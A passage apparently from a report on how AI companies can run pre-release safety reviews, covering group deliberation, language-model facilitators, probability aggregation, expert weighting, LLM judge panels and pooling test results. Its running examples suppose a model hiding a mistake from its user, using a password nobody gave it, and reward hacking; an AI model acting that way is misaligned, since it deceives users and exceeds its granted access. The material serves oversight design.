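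The larger SSHAC studies have three workshops. At the first, participants discuss the important questions and the available data. At the second, they discuss alternative models, and at the third, feedback on the evaluators' preliminary work. Everyone therefore reviews the data before the main debate about models. An AI company could do the same in three short meetings.

Participatory peer review would fill a gap in current audits. An auditor who sees only the finished report can't tell whether the group ignored an alert, but someone who follows the discussion can point this out while there is still time to act. The company would have to let an outsider watch its reviewers disagree, and it may be reluctant to do so.

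The process has four levels, each more complex and expensive than the last, so a company could use a simple version for a minor update and a fuller one for a model near a critical threshold. Studies in Canada, Switzerland, South Africa, Spain and Japan have also used it. In 2024, NRC's *Guidance for Conducting Expert Elicitation in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking Activities* adapted lessons from the process for other technical fields, drawing on three pilot projects.

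Wide use doesn't show that the process gives accurate answers. Most of the estimates can't be checked because damaging earthquakes are too rare at any one site. The NRC also says its 2024 guidance needs further work on social biases, among other subjects, and those are the biases most likely to affect a committee whose members all work for the same company.

### Running the meeting

The group can use the matrix as its agenda and take one item at a time. Both readers report what they saw, and the others ask questions. At this stage, nobody says whether the company should release the model, because people pay less attention to the evidence once they know their colleagues' preferences.

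The chair should give her opinion last. This advice rests mainly on the evidence about rank and early speakers, since no experiment described here tested it directly in a safety review. She should still share what she knows, because leaders tend to bring up unshared information more than others do, and her silence could deprive the group of facts that only she has. If she has heard about a customer complaint, for example, she should report it along with everyone else's observations and save her conclusion for the end.

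Another way to limit early influence is the stepladder technique, in which members join the discussion one at a time. *Extending the stepladder technique* (Rogelberg and O'Connor, 1998) describes an experiment in which groups of four ranked 12 items from a crashed aeroplane by importance for survival in winter. Two people talked for exactly seven minutes, a third joined them for another seven minutes, and then the fourth joined. These groups produced significantly better rankings than groups whose members all worked together from the start. They also outperformed their own most expert members.

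Unlike a safety review, a survival exercise has an answer key, and ranking 12 familiar objects takes much less time than reading transcripts. But letting each newcomer speak before the group has settled on a view would be useful in a safety review too. An outside specialist could join after the staff have discussed an item, report her own observations, and only then hear the staff's views. This might make her less likely to follow the staff the way temporary members tended to follow regular ones on the drug committees.

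The chair can also choose questions that have definite answers. In *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups*, 67 percent of the groups that expected a definite answer solved the mystery, compared with 35 percent of the others. A chair can't honestly tell reviewers that the evidence will prove a model safe, but she can split the question of whether it is safe into smaller ones that evidence can settle, such as whether the model really used the password, who had access to it, and whether the monitor raised an alert.

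Someone should record every observation as it comes up, because summaries written afterwards are unreliable. *Information Sharing and Cognitive Centrality* cites a 1995 finding by Stewart and Stasser that groups summarizing their discussions in writing are more likely to include facts that were widely known beforehand than facts that only one member knew. A warning raised in the meeting can therefore be left out of the minutes, which may be all the chief executive reads.

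A log for the three warnings in the earlier example might look like this:

| Observation | Reported by | Answer | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model hid a mistake from its user, in one transcript | Alignment researcher | Search 2,000 more transcripts for the same behaviour | Open |
| Nobody could explain a monitoring alert | Security researcher | Engineers traced it to a faulty server update and reproduced it | Closed |
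| The model used a password nobody gave it, according to a colleague | Outside evaluator | Find the session log and confirm what happened | Open |

An answer to a logged observation should name a test, an explanation with evidence, or a decision to accept the risk and the person who made it. "Probably a glitch" is not enough, because the group could write that next to any observation. If the reviewer who reported the observation disagrees with the answer, the log should include her objection, and the decision-maker should see both. If the log fills up with trivial entries, the group may need to combine similar ones and answer the critical ones first.

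Dividing a group into advisers and a decision-maker may also increase the attention it gives to unique information, according to research described in the National Communication Association's *Why Can't Groups Focus on New Information?* Perhaps advisers who don't have to agree on a verdict have more reason to tell the decision-maker something new. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group already advises a separate decision-maker, but any benefit would probably be small if that person saw only an agreed recommendation.

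### Real doubters and devil's advocates

When a group agrees too easily, a chair may ask someone to play devil's advocate and argue against the favourite option. This is simple to arrange and makes disagreement less awkward, but it has a weakness that a short calculation can show.

Suppose a reviewer who gives her honest opinion objects to 60 percent of unsafe models and 15 percent of safe ones. Her objection is four times as likely when a model is unsafe (a likelihood ratio of 0.60/0.15, or 4), so it should worry her colleagues. A devil's advocate has to object to every model, so his objection is equally likely whether the model is safe or unsafe, a ratio of 1. The group can learn from facts he finds, but everyone knows that his objection itself is not evidence that the model is unsafe.

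In a 2001 experiment, Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that groups came up with more and better ideas when someone sincerely disagreed than when someone was assigned to disagree.

In the 2006 hidden-profile experiment by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues, disagreement at the start helped even when nobody initially favoured the right option, so a dissenter can be useful even when wrong. If one reviewer wants to delay the release because of a cybersecurity result that turns out to be harmless, the argument may still lead someone else to mention the password. PsyBlog's *Why Groups Fail to Share Information Effectively* also describes research in which groups with more disagreement shared more of the information that not every member had.

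For a company, this means looking for people who already have doubts. The facilitator can compare the first verdict forms before the meeting and, if every estimate is close to 5 percent, invite someone who has criticised the model or the tests. This critic must be able to disagree without harming their career, or they will soon start giving the same opinions as everyone else.

When no one sincerely dissents, assigning a dissenter is better than nothing, provided that the assignment is to find evidence. A reviewer who has to invent objections during the meeting will probably repeat general worries that the group has heard before, but one who has two days to search the raw logs for the strongest sign of danger might find a transcript that no one has read. There is also a risk that the company will cite its devil's advocate as proof that it considered the other side.

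### Language models as facilitators

A facilitator has to keep track of who has spoken, which items nobody has mentioned and whether the group is agreeing too fast. Researchers have begun to test whether language models can do this, with mixed results.

Alsobay and colleagues found that a model facilitator increased information sharing in groups but didn't improve their decisions. In their trial, groups of five had ten minutes to choose a city for a sporting event. Some groups had no help, some saw a written reminder to share information, and the rest had either a human facilitator or OpenAI's GPT-4o, which sent a message every 90 seconds. The human facilitators were ordinary participants with no training.

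Groups facilitated by GPT-4o mentioned about three more of the 30 available facts than groups without a facilitator. GPT-4o addressed quiet members directly in 68 percent of its messages, compared with 25 percent for human facilitators. All five members contributed a new fact in 61 percent of the groups with GPT-4o and 39 percent of those without a facilitator. But 23 percent of the groups with GPT-4o chose the best city, compared with 31 percent of those without a facilitator, and this difference could easily be due to chance.

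The groups often had the facts they needed. If the groups with GPT-4o had counted the pros and cons that came up, 63 percent of them would have chosen the best city. Their decisions depended more on what they heard about the city that had looked best at the start. A better meeting may therefore not be enough, because these groups shared the evidence and still didn't act on it.

Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) got a better result in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*. They asked 138 groups of three to choose between candidates for a university post. After each participant's message, GPT-5 rated how useful it would be to summarise the discussion, encourage a quiet member or argue for another candidate. If the highest rating was above 70 out of 100, GPT-5 sent a message of that kind, either to the whole group or privately to one person. It had no information about the candidates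 except what people wrote in the chat.

Without a facilitator, 15 of 46 groups (32.6 percent) agreed on the best candidate. When a facilitator sent private messages, 26 of 46 groups did (56.5 percent), and the result was the same when the messages went to the whole group. Participants preferred the shared messages, and some disliked the idea of colleagues receiving different ones.

| | Alsobay and colleagues | Córdova and colleagues |
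|---|---|---|
| What members' own information suggested | The same wrong city for all five | A different candidate for each of the three |
| How to identify the best option | Weigh advantages and disadvantages | Count "exceptional" ratings |
| When the model sent a message | Every 90 seconds, or when someone asked | When it rated a message as useful enough |
| Groups that count as correct | A majority chose the best option | All three members chose the best option |
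| Correct without a facilitator | 31% | 32.6% |
| Correct with a language model | 23% | 56.5% |

The starting opinions may explain much of the difference. There were three candidates, so if each member's information favoured a different one, somebody in every group had reason to support the right choice. Nobody in the city experiment's groups had such a reason. A safety review in which everyone has seen the same reassuring results is more like the city experiment, where the facilitator made no measurable difference to the decision.

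The scoring in the university trial also favoured agreement. A group counted as wrong if two members chose the best candidate and one didn't, and groups with a facilitator were much more likely to be unanimous. Some of the improvement may therefore come from persuading a lone dissenter rather than finding a better answer. That can be risky in a safety review, because the dissenter might be the only member who has seen the warning.

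Córdova and colleagues can't say which kind of message helped, because the facilitator used all three. The groups were strangers who met once, online, and the task had a correct answer. The confidence interval is also wide, so the odds of success could have been anywhere from 1.15 to 6.28 times as high with each kind of facilitator. The study included no comparison with a trained human facilitator, which most companies would use for an important release.

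The effects are larger in groups of AI agents. *Consilience* describes a controller that chooses who speaks next and what to ask. It can call on the agent that has spoken least, ask for new evidence, ask an agent to explain a disagreement, or challenge the leading answer. Across 12 models on HiddenBench, the best version averaged 83 percent, compared with 26 percent when the agents took turns in a fixed order. Simple rules worked slightly better than having a language model choose the next step.

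The researchers removed one kind of step at a time. Accuracy fell most when they removed the step that calls on the quietest agent, while removing challenges had only a modest effect. This fits the view that groups need missing facts more than arguments, at least when the facts are enough to answer the question.

The size of the improvement is less certain. Apart from rounding, the controller's scores are all multiples of 1/45, which suggests that it ran on 45 of the 65 HiddenBench tasks, while the scores for fixed turns seem to come from all 65. The controller can also try several next steps from the same point in a conversation and keep the best one, which a human chair can't do. Unlike human experts, the agents don't have careers to worry about.

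A facilitator can introduce its own biases. If its summary leaves out a strange observation, the group may treat the matter as settled, and people who trust the summary won't look at the log. If it sends private messages, each reviewer may get a slightly different account of the evidence. There is also a conflict of interest when a company uses its own model to run a review of that model's successor.

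Leaks are another risk. A facilitator that has read all the forms could reveal one reviewer's verdict before the others have finished theirs, even by asking "why are you more worried than your colleagues?" It could also pass details of a security hole or a dangerous biological method to someone who isn't allowed to see them. In the university trial, GPT-5 could not leak the candidates' private ratings because it never had them.

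A company could copy that design and give the model the assignment matrix but none of the evidence. The matrix would show that the security researcher and the alignment researcher had read the alerts. If neither mentioned the alerts, the model could ask what they had found. It could not judge whether their answers were complete, so a person would still have to check the log against the original alerts.

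## How to combine the judgements mathematically

After the reviewers have read the evidence and privately given their final estimates, the decision-maker may still have ten different numbers. Aggregation combines them into one by a stated rule. Some rules make better use of the reviewers' evidence than others, though none can add evidence the reviewers lacked. The choice of rule can make the result several times larger or smaller.

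### Three kinds of average

Suppose ten reviewers each estimate the chance that a model will cause a serious incident in its first 90 days. Nine say 1 percent and one says 40 percent.

The arithmetic mean is the sum of the probabilities divided by the number of reviewers, which gives (9 × 1 + 40)/10 = 4.9 percent. The median is the middle value of the sorted estimates, which is 1 percent here.

The geometric mean of odds takes more steps. Each probability *p* first becomes odds, *p*/(1 − *p*). The facilitator multiplies the *n* odds together, takes the *n*th root and turns the result back into a probability. Nine reviewers have odds of 1/99 and one has odds of 2/3, so the pooled odds are

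[(1/99)⁹ × 2/3]^(1/10) ≈ 0.0154,

or a probability of 1.5 percent.

The three rules react very differently when one reviewer changes her mind:

| Estimates | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine say 1%, one says 40% | 4.9% | 1% | 1.5% |
| The worried reviewer says 90% instead | 9.9% | 1% | 2.0% |
| One of the nine says one in a billion instead | 4.8% | 1% | 0.3% |

The median ignores how worried the tenth reviewer is. The geometric mean gives her some influence, but one very confident optimist can cancel it, and a single answer of zero makes the pooled figure zero whatever the others answer. A company that uses the geometric mean should therefore set a minimum answer above zero. The arithmetic mean responds most to a high estimate, which is useful when the main fear is missing a rare failure.

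Taking the geometric mean of probabilities without converting them to odds gives inconsistent answers. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) gives the geometric mean of 1 and 99 percent as about 10 percent. If two reviewers gave those probabilities that a model is unsafe, their probabilities that it is safe would be 99 and 1 percent, which have the same mean. The group would then give a 10 percent chance to each outcome, although the two should total 100 percent. Using odds gives 50 percent for each.

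When reviewers give ranges, it is safer to average the probability each reviewer gives to each outcome than to average the ends of the ranges. If one reviewer's 90 percent range is 0 to 10 incidents and another's is 90 to 100, averaging the ends gives 45 to 55, which neither thinks likely. Averaging the probabilities keeps both possibilities. Colson and Cooke cite an analysis of 33 expert studies in which averaging the ends did so poorly that a statistical test would reject its accuracy in 18 of them.

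### Check the outlier before averaging

None of the three averages shows whether the tenth reviewer saw something the others didn't. If she started from the same 1 percent as her colleagues, her odds have risen from 1/99 to 2/3, as if she had seen evidence with a likelihood ratio of 66.

If that evidence is real and the other nine haven't seen it, the group's answer should be about 40 percent. If she misread a log, it should be about 1 percent. The mean of 4.9 percent would be right for someone who thought there was a 10 percent chance that her evidence was real, since (0.1 × 40) + (0.9 × 1) = 4.9. But that 10 percent comes only from her being one reviewer in ten, not from anyone looking at the evidence.

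A large outlier should therefore trigger a check before anyone averages the estimates. A company could set the threshold in advance, for instance at odds at least ten times higher or lower than the median. In this example, any estimate above about 9 percent would qualify. The facilitator would compare the outlying reviewer's observation form with the others and ask someone else to read the transcript or log that worried her. She may have been answering a different question, perhaps by counting minor incidents too. Unusually low estimates deserve the same check, because a reviewer who gives one may know about a safeguard the others missed.

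Everyone then estimates again. If the ten have now seen the same evidence and still disagree about what it means, averaging is a reasonable way to settle on a number.

### When reviewers share some of their evidence

Even when all the estimates agree, their average can be far from what the evidence supports. Suppose three reviewers start from a 1 percent chance that a model is dangerous, or odds of 1/99. All three have seen one worrying finding with a likelihood ratio of 5. Each has also made a separate finding, independent of the rest, with a ratio of 3. Each reviewer's odds are

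1/99 × 5 × 3 = 15/99,

a probability of 13 percent. All three report 13 percent, and so does every kind of average.

Someone who knew all the findings would count each one once, including the shared one. The odds would be 1/99 × 5 × 3³ = 135/99, or a probability of 58 percent. A careless analyst might treat the three reports as independent and so count the shared finding three times, which gives odds of 1/99 × (5 × 3)³ = 3,375/99, or a probability of 97 percent.

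Extremising means moving an average further from the base rate, the probability that people would give before seeing any particular evidence. It makes up for the fact that each reviewer has only part of the evidence. One version is

pooled odds = base odds × (average odds / base odds)^*d*.

If *d* is 1, the average doesn't change. In this example, *d* = 1.81 gives the correct 58 percent. Other groups could report the same three numbers and need a different *d*:

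| What lies behind three reports of 13% | Correct probability | Correct *d* |
|---|---|---|
| All three saw the same evidence | 13% | 1 |
| One shared finding, and one separate finding each | 58% | 1.81 |
| All of their evidence is separate | 97% | 3 |

Extremising therefore helps when reviewers have different evidence and does harm when they have all read the same report. A company that always extremised by a factor of 1.81 would turn 13 percent into 58 percent in the first example, causing a false alarm that no finding supports.

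The base rate matters just as much. Many formulas push the average away from 50 percent, which suits questions where yes and no seem about equally likely beforehand. With the same exponent, such a formula would lower the estimate here from 13 to about 3 percent, even though all the evidence pointed towards danger. If the reviewers had instead started from a 30 percent chance of danger, an average of 13 percent would mean their evidence was reassuring, and extremising should lower the estimate to about 6 percent. People who assess new kinds of AI harm often disagree most about the base rate.

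Analysts can use forecasters' past results to learn how far to adjust their forecasts. Steyvers and Miller (2014) explain that analysts who track experts' judgements over time can find and correct systematic errors. *Distilling the wisdom of crowds* (Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) found that a prediction market beat the simple mean of people's forecasts in a large forecasting tournament. Team forecasts did better than the market once the researchers gave less weight to old forecasts, gave more weight to people with good records, and recalibrated the result. The researchers made these three adjustments together, so the result provides little evidence about extremising alone. A safety committee that makes a handful of major decisions a year has far fewer results to learn from.

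The observation forms solve this more directly. If reviewers list their findings separately from their verdicts, the facilitator can see when three people have reported the same finding. The group can then agree on a likelihood ratio for each finding and multiply by each ratio once. The ratios are still guesses, and two findings may share a hidden cause, such as a bug in the grading software. But a reviewer can question a specific ratio, whereas nobody can tell from three reports of 13 percent which *d* is right.

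### Asking reviewers to predict each other's answers

Sometimes people can't list all the information behind an estimate, or aren't allowed to share it. Researchers have found that also asking each person to predict the others' answers can recover some of what's missing.

#### Pivoting

*Eliciting and Aggregating Forecasts When Information is Shared* (Palley, 2016) points out that a simple average is the best way to combine forecasts when people draw on independent and identical sources of information. When they share information, a simple average is no longer best because it counts the shared information once for every person. *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information is Shared* (Palley and Soll, 2019) proposes a correction called pivoting.

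Suppose every reviewer has read a report that suggests 10 incidents per million sessions. The true rate is 30, and the reviewers' own evidence also suggests 30 on average. Each reviewer gives equal weight to the report and to her own evidence, so the average estimate is 20. Recruiting more reviewers doesn't correct this, because they have read the report too.

Each reviewer then predicts her colleagues' average answer. A reviewer whose own evidence points to 30 has estimated 20, so she expects her colleagues' evidence to point to about 20. She expects them to average that with the report's 10, so she predicts 15. The predictions are closer to the report's figure than the estimates are, which shows which way the report has shifted the group's estimates.

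The simplest version, the minimal pivot, moves the average away from the predictions by the size of the gap:

20 + (20 − 15) = 25.

Rilling (2024), in *Neutral Pivoting*, proposed moving by twice the gap, which gives 30. That is exactly right here only because everyone has private evidence and gives it half the weight. In theory, the best multiple is 1/(*p* × *w*), where *p* is the share of people with private evidence and *w* is the weight they give it, but organisers seldom know either number. Rilling proved that in his model, with a very large crowd, 2 is the largest multiple that keeps the expected squared error no higher than the simple average's for any *p* and *w*.

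He also compared the methods on data from twelve experiments. In some, people saw flips of a biased coin and estimated its chance of landing heads. The table gives the root mean squared error in each task's own units. This measures the typical size of an error and gives large errors more weight.

| Task | Simple average | Minimal pivot | Rilling's pivot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased coin, everyone saw some private flips | 7.5 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
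| Biased coin, only some people saw private flips | 12.8 | 10.7 | 9.4 |
| Calories in pictured food | 419 | 399 | 382 |
| Prices of pictured groceries | 8.9 | 8.3 | 7.8 |
| Winners in a basketball tournament's last 16 | 0.436 | 0.429 | 0.423 |

Both pivots beat the simple average in all twelve experiments, but the improvement varied widely. The minimal pivot reduced the error by 29 percent in the first coin task, where the researchers controlled who saw which flips, and by less than 2 percent in the basketball task.

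Safety reviews differ from these experiments in ways that should make a company cautious. The smallest group in the experiments had 46 people. Palley and Soll also found that the minimal pivot tended to help most when a coin's true chance of heads was near 50 percent, and less when it was near 0 or 100. Rare failures have probabilities near 0, where the minimal pivot can produce impossible answers. If reviewers estimate 2 percent on average and expect their colleagues to say 5, it gives 2 + (2 − 5) = −1 percent.

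Reviewers also need some idea of what their colleagues know. If the three reviewers who each reported 13 percent assume that the others have seen only the shared finding, they will predict that the others report about 5 percent. The minimal pivot then gives 21 percent and Rilling's gives 29, both better than 13 but well short of 58. If a reviewer wrongly thinks that everyone has seen her finding, she will predict 13 percent, and the correction disappears. Showing her the matrix of who reads which evidence could therefore make her prediction more useful.

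#### The surprisingly popular answer

For questions with a few possible answers, *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposed choosing the answer that gets more votes than people predicted. When people were asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, most said yes, because it is a large and famous city, and expected nearly everyone to agree. Those who knew that the capital is Harrisburg said no, but also expected most people to say yes. "No" therefore got more votes than predicted, which made it the "surprisingly popular" answer, and it was correct.

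To see why this works, suppose that 60 percent of people would say yes if Philadelphia were not the capital, and 90 percent would if it were. People know these two percentages but not which situation they are in, so they predict a yes vote between 60 and 90 percent. If the actual yes vote is 60 percent, it is lower than predicted, so the method selects "no" even though most people said yes.

Across 490 questions, the method made 21.3 percent fewer errors than a majority vote. The improvement was 48 percent on state capitals and 14 percent on general knowledge. The questions also included skin lesions, which dermatologists classified as benign or malignant, and works of art, which people sorted by price.

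The art questions most resemble a search for rare failures. Professionals know that few works sell for more than $30,000, so they usually guess a lower price for one they don't recognise. Each guess is sensible, but adding up the votes counts that shared knowledge once for every person. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30 percent chance of pricing it above $30,000, but the majority did so only 10 percent of the time. The surprisingly popular method in effect lowered the share of votes needed for a high price from 50 to about 25 percent. Votes by reviewers who know that most models turn out to be safe may need a similar correction.

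According to Nature Asia, each experiment used groups of 20 to 50 people. In a committee of five, each vote counts for 20 percent, so a single person can decide the result. Suppose the members predict on average that 85 percent will vote "safe". If one of them votes "unsafe", the actual figure is 80 percent, which is below the prediction, so "unsafe" wins. If each member has a 5 percent chance of wrongly objecting to a safe model, the method would reject 23 percent of safe models (1 − 0.95⁵).

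The method also relies on honest and informed predictions. A manager who wants a release could predict that hardly anyone will vote "safe", which would make that answer look surprisingly popular. Prelec and colleagues suggest a scoring system that rewards truthful answers. In MIT News' *Better wisdom from crowds*, the economist Aurelien Baillon raised the concern that people who have no idea what others think may predict an even split, in which case the method gives the same result as a majority vote.

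The method is attractive for safety reviews partly because it doesn't need past questions or an answer that anyone can later verify. But it can't go beyond the respondents' evidence. If all of them have seen misleading tests, the surprisingly popular answer may be wrong too.

A small committee could use the predictions without the formula. Prelec told MIT News that people who expect to be in the minority "deserve some extra attention". A reviewer who votes "unsafe" and predicts that everyone else will vote "safe" probably believes she knows something they don't, and the facilitator can ask her what it is.

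### Cooke's performance weights

The rules so far give every reviewer the same weight without testing their judgement. Risk analyst Roger Cooke's Classical Model gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions. These questions come from the experts' own field, and the experts don't know the answers, but the organisers do or will learn them later. Experts usually answer with a median and a 90 percent range.

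Each expert gets two scores. One is for calibration, which Colson and Cooke prefer to call statistical accuracy. It asks how probable results as bad as the expert's would be if her stated probabilities were right. About one answer in ten should fall outside her 90 percent ranges. If two of ten do, she may just be unlucky, because a perfectly calibrated expert would miss at least two about 26 percent of the time. If seven do, luck is a poor explanation, since that would happen about once in 110,000 times. (The full score also checks how often the answers fall above and below her medians.)

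The other score is for informativeness, which rewards narrow ranges. Without it, an expert could do well by giving ranges so wide that they were useless. The method multiplies the two scores, gives no weight to experts whose calibration falls below a cutoff, and weights the rest in proportion to the product. For example:

| Reviewer | Calibration | Informativeness | Product | Weight | Estimated risk |
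|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.30 | 1/3 | 4% |
| B | 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.60 | 2/3 | 10% |
| C | 0.0001 | 2.5 | 0.00025 | 0 | 1% |

The weighted estimate is 8 percent, compared with 5 percent if all three reviewers count equally. Reviewer C gives the narrowest ranges, but they almost always miss the true value. Calibration scores can differ by a factor of thousands within one panel, while informativeness usually differs by much less, so an expert can't make up for bad calibration by giving narrow ranges.

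#### Do the weights work on new questions?

Experts seem to differ enough in accuracy to make weighting their judgements worthwhile. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert elicitation*, report that fewer than a third of the individual experts in 33 studies were statistically accurate. The studies took place between 2006 and 2015, and each used a panel of 4 to 21 experts who answered 7 to 17 test questions.

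In the 2017 analysis of the same studies, performance weights beat equal weights in all but one study when the researchers tested the weights on the same questions they had used to set them. That test favours performance weights, because they already reflect who did well on those questions. A fairer test uses some of the questions to set the weights and the rest to test them. When Colson and Cooke set the weights with 80 percent of the questions, performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result this strong would happen about once in 1,000 times.

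On new questions, performance weights gave about twice as much information as equal weights, but their statistical accuracy was only about 75 percent as high. They scored better overall because their ranges were narrower, which raises the combined score a lot. That may be a good trade for choosing between two fish-management plans, but a safety review committee worried about rare and extreme outcomes could reasonably prefer the wider ranges that equal weights produce.

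Other researchers have found weaker results for performance weights. Colson and Cooke describe a 2008 analysis by Robert Clemen, who left out one test question at a time, set the weights using the others, and checked how well the weighted panel predicted the missing answer. Performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, and chance would produce a result at least that good about 21 percent of the time. Lin and Cheng used the same approach and found a significant advantage across 28 studies, but no significant difference when they expanded the analysis to 40.

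Cooke argues that leaving out one question at a time is unfair to his method. Suppose one expert thinks a coin lands heads 80 percent of the time and another says 20 percent. After equal numbers of heads and tails, the two experts deserve equal weight, and their combined prediction is 50 percent heads. If the analyst leaves out one of the tails, the remaining tosses favour the first expert four to one, and the weighted prediction of heads rises to 68 percent. The analyst then scores this prediction on the missing tail, which it gave a 32 percent chance. The same thing happens in reverse with each missing head, so the weighted panel looks worse than it is.

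The argument is sound for that example, though it doesn't show how much of the disagreement it explains. Colson and Cooke also say that Lin and Cheng's program gave different values from the standard software, so coding may account for some of the disagreement. Since Cooke invented the method, a test by people with no stake in it would be more persuasive. Even then, nobody usually learns the true values of the quantities the experts were hired to estimate, so almost all of the evidence comes from the test questions.

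The method also takes a lot of work. Hanea and Nane call it "fairly demanding" in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*. A company could more easily justify the work for a model near a critical threshold than for a minor update.

### Test questions for harms that have never happened

An AI company can't test reviewers on past catastrophes of the kind it fears, because there haven't been any. It has to use questions about other things and hope that skill carries over. Some possibilities are:

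- How often did an earlier model misbehave in a specific way after release? A reviewer who hadn't seen OpenAI's figure for calculator hacking by GPT-5.4, for example, could estimate it.
- How many of the next 2,000 internal test runs will show a particular behaviour?
- What did a new model score on a test that the company has run but not yet shown to the reviewers?
- How many of last quarter's monitoring alerts did engineers trace to software faults?

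These questions concern AI systems, and the company can score the answers within weeks. They also test whether reviewers know roughly how often odd behaviour occurs, which matters when they interpret a single strange transcript. But someone who estimates common faults well can still be bad at judging whether a model would help a terrorist, and no study described here shows that the first skill predicts the second.

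The choice of questions used to weight the reviewers could largely determine the combined figure. In the Forecasting Research Institute's debate on AI catastrophe, the sceptics, most of whom were superforecasters, gave far lower estimates than the concerned experts. Weights based on questions about elections and wars would probably pull the combined figure towards the sceptics, while questions about how fast AI capabilities improve might favour the concerned experts. Anyone who selects the questions after learning the reviewers' opinions can therefore influence the result, so the company should have someone who isn't involved in the release decision choose them before those opinions are known.

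A few test questions are not enough to set experts' weights. Colson and Cooke found that the weights varied widely when they were based on only a small part of the test set, and most of their studies used at least ten questions. The questions should also cover several fields, or a cybersecurity specialist may lose influence over the estimate of a cybersecurity risk because she knows little about biology. Good test scores don't remove a conflict of interest. A reviewer whose bonus depends on the launch has a reason to understate the risk of releasing the model, even if she has no reason to be dishonest on a test question about last quarter's alerts.

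For most reviews, equal weights and a careful look at outliers are probably enough. Scoring reviewers' forecasts is still worthwhile, because after several years the company would know whether differences in reviewers' accuracy were large and stable enough to justify unequal weights.

### Panels of language models

Companies often use language models as judges, for example to decide whether another model's response was harmful. A panel of different models should share fewer errors than copies of one model, but can still share many.

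Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven developers on tasks such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each item, and Kohli treated their most common answer as correct. He then calculated the effective number of votes, the number of fully independent judges whose average would be as reliable as the panel's. For *n* judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, it is

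*n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ].

This rearranges the earlier formula for the error of an average. On the main set of 1,000 items, the average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent votes. With that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6.

| Set of items | Panel's accuracy | Best single judge | Predicted accuracy if judges were independent |
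|---|---|---|---|
| Main set | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Same task, other sentences | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Choosing the better of two responses | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

Unanimous verdicts were much less reliable than they looked. When all nine judges agreed on an item in the main set, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time, compared with the about 0.02 percent that would be expected if the judges were independent.

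Choosing judges from different developers did little to help. In each of the three most similar pairs, the two judges came from different companies, and the closest pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike. The more sophisticated voting rules that were stable closed at most 11 percent of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy predicted for independent judges, even though some used the correct answers to set the weights.

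Kohli's results have limits. Many of the sentences were ambiguous, so some "errors" may be reasonable readings that most people didn't choose. The tasks were all classification or simple preference, and developers have since released stronger models. Picking the best single judge also requires correct answers to compare against, which a company may not have for a new kind of failure.

A panel can be useful even with few effective votes. *SynthAVE* (2026), a paper on labelling products for online shops, used a panel of 21 combinations of models and prompts. The panel was equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes, similar to Kohli's result, yet it did better than every individual judge. Errors were more correlated within a model family (0.53 on average) than between families (0.34), so adding a different model helped more than adding another prompt. Kohli found a much smaller gap between within-family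 and cross-family correlations, so a company should measure the correlations among its own judges.

This requires a sample of transcripts that people have labelled carefully, including some with known failures. The sample can also reveal failures that every judge misses, which no voting rule could detect. If nine models unanimously approve 10,000 transcripts, people should still read some of them.

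### From a probability to a decision

How much risk is acceptable depends on how much harm an incident or a delay would cause and who would be harmed in each case, so reviewers can't determine it from a pooled probability alone.

The simple rule for deciding whether to investigate a warning also works for delaying a release. A delay that costs $5 million and would prevent a $200 million incident is worthwhile when the probability of the incident is above 2.5 percent.

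For the ten reviewers in the first example, the decision would then depend on the averaging rule. The arithmetic mean of 4.9 percent would lead to delay, while the median of 1 percent and the geometric mean of 1.5 percent would lead to release. An executive who sees the estimates first can pick the rule that gives the answer she prefers, so the company should set both the rule and the threshold in advance. The arithmetic mean is the natural choice if the company thinks each reviewer is equally likely to be right, because expected loss is proportional to probability.

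Choosing the right rule doesn't help if the threshold leaves out other people's losses. Suppose an incident would cost $1 billion, of which the company would pay $100 million and its users and other businesses would pay the rest. If the company counts only its own losses, its threshold is 5 percent, and it would release the model under all three averages. Counting everyone's losses lowers the threshold to 0.5 percent, and the company would then delay under all three.

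## How to pool test evidence from separate teams

Evidence pooling combines the teams' underlying observations, such as their test runs, before anyone draws a conclusion from them. An average of the teams' opinions, by contrast, does not show how much testing each opinion is based on.

Suppose four teams test the same model to see whether it uses a login credential that nobody gave it:

| Team | Failures | Runs | Failure rate | 95 percent interval |
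|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 400 | 0% | 0 to 0.92% |
| B | 1 | 600 | 0.17% | 0.004 to 0.93% |
| C | 0 | 300 | 0% | 0 to 1.22% |
| D | 2 | 700 | 0.29% | 0.03 to 1.03% |
| All four | 3 | 2,000 | 0.15% | 0.03 to 0.44% |

Each end of the exact interval is the rate at which a result this extreme would occur only 2.5 percent of the time. If the true rate were 0.44 percent, 2,000 runs would produce three or fewer failures that rarely, and if it were 0.03 percent, they would produce three or more that rarely. (The rule of three gives a lower limit for a clean test because it allows 5 percent at one end instead of 2.5 percent at each.)

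The pooled upper limit, 0.44 percent, is less than half of any single team's. Averaging the four teams' upper limits couldn't give a figure that low, because an average can't be lower than the smallest value in it, here 0.92 percent. Averaging the four failure rates gives 0.11 percent instead of the pooled rate of 0.15 percent, because it counts team C's 300 runs as heavily as team D's 700.

Pooling the evidence also lets someone compare the three failures. If all three happened when the agent was running out of time, time pressure may be part of the cause. If the teams had reported only their opinions, such as "probably a glitch" from team B and "a minor concern" from team D, no formula could have recovered that pattern.

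### When the total misleads

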